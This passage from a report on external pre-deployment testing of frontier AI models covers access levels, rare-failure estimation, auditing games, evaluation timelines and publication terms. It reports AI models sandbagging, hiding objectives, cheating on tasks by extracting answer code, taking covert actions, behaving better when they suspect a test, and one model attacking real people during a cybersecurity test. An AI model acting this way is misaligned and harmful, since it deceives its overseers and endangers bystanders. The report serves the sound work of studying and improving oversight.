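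Besides adding runs, evaluators can use a better method. Kaur shows that a clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the method would probably have exposed an unsafe model. If a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, one failure by the team shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to shift the odds as far, if the evaluator were trying to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. These numbers are illustrative, but a gap like this is why an evaluator might prefer fine-tuning or gradient access to a larger allowance of queries.

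By the same reasoning, a method can also be too powerful. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models cannot distinguish them. Fine-tuning could have this fault if it taught the model a dangerous skill it did not already have.

### Measuring a rare answer directly

An evaluator who can read output probabilities can calculate how likely a rare answer is without sampling until it appears. Suppose a developer has told a model to keep a door code secret, and the evaluator wants to know how often it will answer a certain question with "The code is 4182". The evaluator submits the question together with that reply, and the software returns the probability of each token in the reply, given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. If the reply consisted of three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, the result would be 0.0001,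 or 1 in 10,000. This takes one pass through the model, whereas in ordinary sampling the reply would appear about once in 10,000 attempts.

The API has to support this kind of scoring. Some APIs return only the few most likely tokens at each position, which may not include a token needed to score a rare answer.

The larger limitation is that the figure covers only one exact wording, while "It's 4182" and many other replies would also give away the code. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had to go back to sampling to measure whether a model gave correct harmful instructions in any wording, using 100 and sometimes 500 replies per query. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer also changes with that reasoning.

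Jones and colleagues mainly wanted to predict failures among far more queries than a tester can try. They measured how likely each query in a small set was to produce the unwanted behaviour, fitted a line to the ten highest scores (on a transformed scale) and extended it to a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries will resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful when attackers change their approach.

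Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to cover many wordings with less computation. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its activations that pushed it towards harmful replies. They then sampled replies from this version, had a classifier judge each one, and weighted each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, a harmful reply that was 100 times as likely in the unsafe version counted as one hundredth of a reply.

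This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it generally took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But the tester needs output probabilities and the ability to change activations, which no company in the Future of Life Institute's comparison reported giving outsiders. The estimate also depends on the classifier, which may not recognise every harmful reply.

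A failure may also be rare because few prompts trigger it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied this in small models with a single target token and found that importance sampling worked better than random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) looked at probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It reported that for the rarest targets, a form of importance sampling that searches for triggering prompts often found none and wrongly estimated the probability as zero.

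### How the three dimensions depend on one another

More of one kind of access can make another more useful or partly make up for its absence. Full transcripts of the developer's tests help little if evaluators have no time to read them. If the developer cannot offer more time, output probabilities may help, because they give more precise measurements from fewer samples. Records of how the filters work also save time, because evaluators can go straight to the likely gaps. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a developer worried about disclosing trade secrets in its records could offer deeper access to the model instead.

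Such exchanges have limits. A developer can compensate for a shortage of time when the aim is a more precise measurement, but it cannot replace internal access with documents when the fault is visible only inside the model. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden trigger, perhaps an odd phrase, that makes a model misbehave. An evaluator with only black-box access will struggle to find one, even with the full training data, because there are too many possible phrases to try. White-box access makes the search easier, but the evaluator then needs time to build probes and other tools.

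Apollo Research proposes a simpler rule for choosing the combination. Outside evaluators would receive the same kinds of access that the developer's own testers relied on, or something equivalent, unless the developer could show that the evaluators did not need it. The evaluators could enforce this only if they knew how the internal tests were done, so the developer would have to share at least some of its records.

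### Inspecting a model through an API

Shevlane's idea of sending the developer an analysis tool to run can work through an API while the weights stay on the developer's server. The tool might record the activations in layer 20 while the model answers a question, set some of them to zero and report how the answer changes. Fine-tuning can work the same way. The evaluator uploads examples, the server trains a copy of the model on them, and the evaluator questions the new version.

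Casper and colleagues call the most generous form of this "de facto white-box" access. The evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters, including the weights.

Researchers already work this way with open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a public research service that hosts models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which is too big for most university computers. A researcher writes the experiment in ordinary Python, and the NNsight software converts it into a list of operations and sends them to the NDIF server. The service shows that remote inspection is practical for very large models, but not that a server could protect the weights from a determined thief, since anyone can download those models.

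The server can also withhold the raw numbers. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing their exact values, or switch off part of a network without knowing what values it held. One of their interviewees thought researchers could map some of a model's inner structure without seeing the numbers, but another said any such service would reveal a good deal about the model's design, such as the number and size of its components.

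A developer could go further and offer outside evaluators a single ready-made control. Anthropic has suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in its own tests of Claude models. Apollo Research wants developers that do this to offer outsiders a "steerable endpoint", a version of the API with an equivalent control. Evaluators could then see how a model behaves when it is less inclined to treat the situation as a test, without handling the activations themselves.

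Charnock and colleagues warn that even when the weights stay on the server, activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of a model, so the developer has to control what the server sends back as well as who can connect. Stricter limits make theft harder, but they rule out experiments that the developer did not anticipate. The evaluator has to trust that the server ran the experiment on the right model and returned the true result.

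## What deeper access has been shown to find

In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of closed models could do little more than send prompts and read the replies. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so evaluators have to guess which might cause trouble. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much, because language models often give reasons that do not match how they reached an answer.

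Gradients and fine-tuning allow stronger attacks, and Casper and colleagues thought that internal access could also supply evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from prompts. For example, a black-box tester checking whether a model panders to users' political views can only collect replies in which it does not. But if a classifier trained on the model's activations cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to their politics.

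Casper and colleagues based this argument on a review of earlier research, not an experiment comparing levels of access. They acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive, and the clearest evidence that gradients strengthen attacks came from image models. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* pointed out that black-box tests are also easy to repeat and work the same way on any model.

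### What a clean result is worth

Deeper access is most useful if it lets evaluators catch more dangerous models without raising many more false alarms. Let p be the chance, before the test, that a model is dangerous. Let s be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is then:

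p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and a test wrongly flags 5% of the 900 safe ones and clears the other 855. If the test catches 60% of the dangerous models, it clears the other 40, so 40 of the 895 cleared models (4.5%) are dangerous. If deeper access raises the catch rate to 90%, the test clears only 10 dangerous models, which are 1.2% of the 865 cleared.

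The better test matters more when the model is more likely to be dangerous to begin with. If the starting chance of danger were 30%, a clean result from the better test would lower it to 4.3%, about the same as a clean result from the weaker test would for a model that started at 10%.

False alarms have little effect on the value of a clean result. If the better test flagged 20% of safe models instead of 5%, a model with a clean result would still have only a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. But only a third of the flagged models would be dangerous, down from two thirds, and a developer might start to ignore the warnings.

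These rates are invented. Researchers can't measure the real rates directly on frontier models because nobody knows for certain which of those models are dangerous. Instead, they train models to have a known fault and see whether testers can find it.

### Recovering suppressed knowledge

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied "unlearning", training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to suppress biology knowledge that someone could misuse. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that used only prompts and six that altered the model's activations or weights.

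The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. The unlearning method that performed best overall cut this to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The strongest prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a black-box tester might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The strongest attack on the model's internals raised the score to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. UK AISI also contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 models.

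Fine-tuning is useful even for testing a model that the public can only prompt, because it can give evaluators a cautious estimate of how much a prompt attack that nobody has invented yet might recover. Che and colleagues used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcomes when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when some were attacks on the model's internals.

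Relearning the biology during fine-tuning is unlikely to explain most of the effect. On six of the eight methods, a single weight update based on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points, and that is very little training from which to learn a subject. The more serious limitation is that all 65 models came from the same small model, and larger ones might behave differently.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

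In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group tries to find it. In a game that Marks and others ran in 2025, four teams with different access searched a model for a concealed objective, a form of reward hacking. Three of the teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore discover an objective a model has learned to hide, but with only four teams it is hard to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

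*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that UK AISI designed with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. The other three were harmless, although two had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

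In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to check the models' activations for signs of deception. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also fine-tune the models on a few correct answers. If a model's score then jumped, it might have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. To succeed, the team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each harmless one.

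| Model | Actual behaviour | Estimate without fine-tuning | Estimate with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

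The blue team lost both phases. After the first, it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. Its success with Oak was partly luck, because the team was most confident that Oak had held back on a set of reasoning questions, which was wrong, and less confident about the hacking tasks, where Oak did hold back.

The probes did better than the prompts. They correctly signalled deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but they also gave false alarms in response to the harmless models' unusual behaviour. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, although relying on them would have improved its predictions somewhat.

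Fine-tuning was the most effective method. The blue team used it to catch Cedar and clear Maple, but ran out of time to fine-tune any model on the hacking tasks or to fine-tune Yew at all. The researchers' later analysis suggests that with more time the team would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew.

Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much for a dangerous-capability test, because the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it.

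The game involved one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round. The red team made both sandbaggers in the final round by training the same open model directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning might be less effective on a model that underperformed to pursue its own goals.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, weakens any test that relies on output alone. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the tester sees only the better behaviour.

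In the earlier example, the weaker test flagged 60% of dangerous models. If every dangerous model recognised the test and behaved like a safe one, the test would flag only 5% of them, the same share as for safe models. A clean result would then leave the chance of danger unchanged at 10%. More runs would not help, because they would only show more precisely how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

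Apollo Research notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated during evaluations that they might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model said so often that it was being tested.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave the same way. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for not making this clear. Anthropic had one AI model examine the internal activity behind Mythos 5.2's test transcripts and another score the evidence. The scores indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found almost nothing in Anthropic's report about whether those choices were better or worse than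 those the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a test with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

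Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, but good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret.

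### Apollo Research's case for white-box access

Apollo Research centred its May 2026 argument for white-box access on evaluation awareness. It began with an experiment on the model o3, conducted with OpenAI, that needed more than standard black-box access. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. When they deleted the parts of its reasoning that mentioned a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

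Editing a model's reasoning does not help if the model never mentions its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's activations 6.5% of the time, while the model voiced awareness 0.8% of the time. With a different tool, which turns activations into written descriptions, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time in a case where the model never mentioned a test. Apollo expects the gap between unspoken and stated awareness to matter more in future, because safety training may make models better at concealing their reasoning. UK AISI's pre-release tests suggest a similar trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

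When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of bad behaviour became somewhat more common. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports a similar result for Claude 4.5, which gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests but misbehaved 8% of the time in one trial with the patterns suppressed.

Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the result of a black-box test. It wants evaluators to have access to a model's activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect awareness or sandbagging, even if the model's output rarely shows suspicion of being tested. Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it would receive this access itself.

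The size of the effect varies between models, including between the two versions of Fable, so it is probably safer to measure it each time than to assume it. Changing a model's activations can also produce behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* argues that producing a behaviour this way does not imply that a prompt could produce it. The 8% figure for Claude 4.5 is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it does not estimate how often users would see such behaviour.

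Evaluators can sometimes learn as much by changing the prompt as by changing the model's activations. peralice's *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built to produce a marker as a sign of unspoken evaluation awareness. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the situation was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and worked better than changing the activations. A line saying that the model was in real use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a model that is in use. Prompts like these work only while the model treats them as true, so Apollo's argument would become stronger if models learned to discount them.

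### Where internal methods added little

*AuditBench* provides some of the strongest evidence that seeing more of a model does not always help. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

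With chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box and raised this to between 52% and 58%. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, then got replies in ways a chat window does not allow, such as writing the first words of the tested model's answer. A developer that offered "black-box access" without these options would withhold the methods that worked best.

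Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the success rate on the easiest models to investigate from 40% to 47% on average, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess. One tool, which pushed models towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then wasted time on false leads.

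Internal tools did help in some cases. One of the models was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into patterns that people can interpret, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. However, two of the black-box tools each succeeded in 15. *Activation Oracles* (2025) had reported a more favourable comparison for the oracle, which matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks that involved models keeping secrets.

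Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, suspected that some apparent successes of tools that inspect a model's internals came from faults that evaluators could have found by asking the model. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a hidden rule to ten facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some explained it falsely, and some were not trained to explain themselves. An AI system saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one internal tool, and had to predict the rest.

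When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other well-known techniques gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues consider this an easy setting because each rule was simple and depended on at most four of the ten facts. They therefore doubt that methods that struggle here would work in real audits.

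It is uncertain how far these results apply to frontier models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results with planted behaviours can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that a tool's advantage may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so internal tools could do even worse on real faults.

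If the pattern carries over, access to fine-tuning is easier to justify than access to activations. Both UK AISI and Che et al. found that fine-tuning revealed abilities that prompting did not, whereas tools that read activations have had mixed results. The main exception is unspoken evaluation awareness, which fine-tuning does not reveal.

Deeper access also takes more skill to use. In *AuditBench*, a sparse autoencoder picked up patterns related to programming competitions in a model whose hidden fault was cheating on programming tests. The AI agent investigating the model saw this clue but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The raw output of the internal tools was so long and noisy that Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter it in several stages before the agent could use it. Human experts might do better, but UK AISI's blue team also did not trust a useful signal from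 its probes.

The blue team did not finish, even though it had 240 person-hours (a week and a half of full-time work for four people) and had prepared most of its methods beforehand. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators on that schedule could probably fine-tune a model on a few examples but would have little time to build and check new probes.

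## The stages and timing of an outside evaluation

An outside evaluation begins before the evaluator receives the model and ends well after the last test. The developer and evaluator first agree on what to test and on what terms, choose which version of the model to use, and set up access. The evaluator then tries to bring out the model's full ability, runs the tests, checks the results and reports to the developer, which often reviews the text before publication. METR went through these stages with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and was unusually frank in its report about what went wrong (METR, 2026).

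### Agreeing the scope and terms

The evaluator and the developer first need to agree on the question the evaluation will answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes tests of what a model can do at its best, comparisons between models, and tests of whether safeguards withstand an attack. A comparison needs the same tools and budget for every model, whereas a test of a model's best performance needs whatever tools suit that model. Without this agreement, readers may mistake a score from a comparison for the limit of what the model can do.

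Outside evaluators sometimes review a developer's tests rather than run their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to see how dangerous a criminal could make them. Few outside organisations could have repeated such large experiments, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the final experiments.

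The next step is a contract, usually with a non-disclosure agreement. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues say the contract should cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection. They warn that it may be hard to anticipate every form of access the evaluator will need, so a contract that lists only the obvious ones can delay the work later.

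OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and computing credit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them and did the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without any company's involvement.

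The evaluator can do much of its work before the model arrives. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes writing and reviewing tests in advance, along with a draft report that included the kinds of headline statement the institute expected to make. Only the final prompts and settings had to wait for the model. This saves time, but it helps less if the model behaves in ways the prepared tests cannot handle.

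### Fixing the model version

The developer supplies one or more checkpoints, and the evaluator has to know which one produced each result. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the evaluator has to repeat the earlier tests or report the results from before and after as two incomplete sets. During one short evaluation, for example, Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. The Frontier Model Forum points out that anyone who wants to repeat the tests later may also need a nearly identical version of the model.

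A developer could also replace the model with a weaker version without telling the evaluator, whether by mistake, to save computing power or to get a better result. The evaluator can't tell from a model's name in an API which weights are producing the replies. It can ask similar questions at the beginning and end of the test and compare the scores, but this would reveal only a much weaker substitute. If the model answers about 70% of 200 questions correctly each time, chance alone could easily move the score by up to nine percentage points. An evaluator with access to output probabilities can detect smaller changes by sending the same prompt both times and comparing the numbers.

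### Setting up access

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex (its software for coding agents) and answers to a questionnaire about risks.

Rate limits, or caps on queries, matter most when tasks are long. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% requires 3,000 runs without a failure. If an API allows 20 sessions at once and each task takes an hour, those runs take 150 hours, or more than six days of continuous use, not counting any repeats.

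Faults in the connection or the tools, such as a missing file or a command that times out, can make a model fail a task it might otherwise have completed. The evaluator may then conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* therefore requires the people who write a test to show that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one example. They must also run the test on a frontier model and read the logs by hand to look for API errors and broken tools.

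### Bringing out the model's full ability

The scaffolding, or harness, around a model can determine whether an ability appears. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could still use it.

The token budget also affects the score. When UK AISI raised the budget in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A score measured under a limited budget is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because an attack that works one time in fifty may still be worth trying if attempts are cheap.

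Evaluators can also overestimate a model's abilities if they adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring. UK AISI uses separate tasks for the two steps.

OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks evaluators who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. This should mean fewer tests underestimate a model. It also makes evaluators partly dependent on the developer's view of what a strong test is, so they still need time to try their own methods.

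### Running the tests and checking for anomalies

This stage produces scores and transcripts. Evaluators usually repeat tasks because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also usually compare the scores with those of people or earlier models. AI systems often do the grading. UK AISI checks these automatic graders against human experts, since a faulty grader can distort every result.

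Evaluators then have to read transcripts to check whether the scores reflect the model's abilities. The model may have cheated, refused a task it could have done, or seen the answers during training. The task may have been impossible. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which is hard to rule out. When Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or block its release, the model still answered correctly. But 52% of its reasoning transcripts in that test showed at least moderate signs that it suspected it was in an alignment evaluation.

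METR's main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the "50% time horizon", failed at this stage. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
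|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well have been right, but it depended partly on evidence from the company whose model METR was testing.

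### Reporting, review and publication

The developer normally sees the results first. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. In six days, a developer can adjust a filter or postpone a launch, but it can hardly retrain the model and have the evaluator test it again. Sharing results is also difficult for UK AISI because it wants to tell developers enough to fix a problem without revealing its full testing method.

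*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. It suggests that executives, the board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report, and that the public may receive a summary or redacted version.

The contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 give the company much more control than a right to correct errors. Evaluators must get written approval before they publish their work. The contract terms and anything an unreleased model produces count as confidential. One excerpt lifts the restriction on results from the publicly released version but explicitly keeps it for other versions. An evaluator who finds something alarming in a helpful-only model or an early checkpoint may therefore still need permission to publish it, even after the launch. Under the same excerpt,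 most confidentiality duties end after two years, but trade secrets remain protected.

According to METR, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations informally understood that the review was for confidential information, not for conclusions about risk, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", although it supported the arrangement as a way to try out evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

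Readers can trust a report more if the evaluator has the final say over its conclusions and the contract limits redactions to defined kinds of information, such as trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Readers also need to know when something has been redacted. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it disclosed that it had read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

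Reports also need to disclose the access behind a result, since "no dangerous ability found" means little if the evaluator spent three days with a model that refused most requests. OpenAI recommends that reports describe the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for anomalies. Its list omits how long the evaluator had the model and who approved the text. METR's report on Sol covers the text's approval but gives no testing dates.

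*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its system. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and automatically withdraw those findings when the conditions change.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on the least they need to do credible work. The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for independent outside evaluations, in 2025. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* summarises it, an evaluation should meet these minimum conditions:

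- enough technical access for the question, with open-ended queries as the minimum and access to the model's internals as the ideal;
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results;
- openness about the methods.

A developer's right to approve the text is hard to reconcile with the evaluator's control over how it presents its results, even if the developer never abuses that right. The standard also leaves much to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues note that it requires "sufficient technical access" without specifying when an evaluator needs each kind of access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* adds that organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure wrote most such standards, and that these may not suit evaluators with fewer resources.

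Governments are also working on common methods. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). UK AISI expects the guidance to make results easier to compare.

AEF-1 says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives the same figure for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation.

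### How long evaluators have had

Few evaluators have had that long. The following testing periods come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled from developers' and evaluators' reports and miclchen spot-checked.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week |
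| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
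| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least two or three days of attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

The list includes only evaluations with a published duration, so they may not be typical of the industry. An evaluator who gets access a week before launch also has less than a week to test, because writing up the results takes part of that time.

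GPT-5 has the longest window in the table. METR first got access four weeks, or 20 business days, before the release, but delivered its preliminary results after about 17 business days. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the recommended 20.

Charnock and colleagues write that longer tests take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. Anthropic described the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as arranged at "fairly short notice".

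Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and says it had even less time for testing. It decided to give no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. The difficulty appears to have been that the model kept saying it was being tested, the problem reported in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Preparing tests in advance would not have been enough, since Apollo needed new experiments for the behaviour it had just observed. By declining, it at least avoided giving Anthropic a clean result that the evidence did not support.

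### What fits into one week and into four

UK AISI's *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing. Testers move up a tier if they find something surprising or worrying. The light tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The standard tier adds manual work on elicitation, new attacks and some testing by experts, and takes another one or two weeks. The elevated tier takes several weeks. It involves lengthy attacks on the model by experts and may include human uplift studies.

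One working week is enough for automated tests only if the evaluator has prepared them in advance and nothing goes wrong. The evaluator might spend a day connecting its software to the API, two days running tests, one day reading transcripts and one day writing. If it finds widespread cheating in the transcripts on the fourth day, it can report the cheating but has no time to redesign the tasks. A week of testing can therefore show that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

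Four weeks are enough for both the light and standard tiers, even if each takes the full two weeks. The evaluator can follow up a surprising result, try several harnesses, repeat tests after fixing a fault and, if the developer allows it, fine-tune the model. The elevated tier still does not fit if it has to wait for the results of the other two, so an evaluator who expects a large jump in capability would have to start that tier at the beginning or ask for more than 20 business days.

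These durations predate models that can work on a single task for many hours. Testing such models makes each run longer, but AI agents can now save time by writing test code and reading transcripts, so it is hard to say whether the total time has grown or shrunk.

### Testing a proxy model

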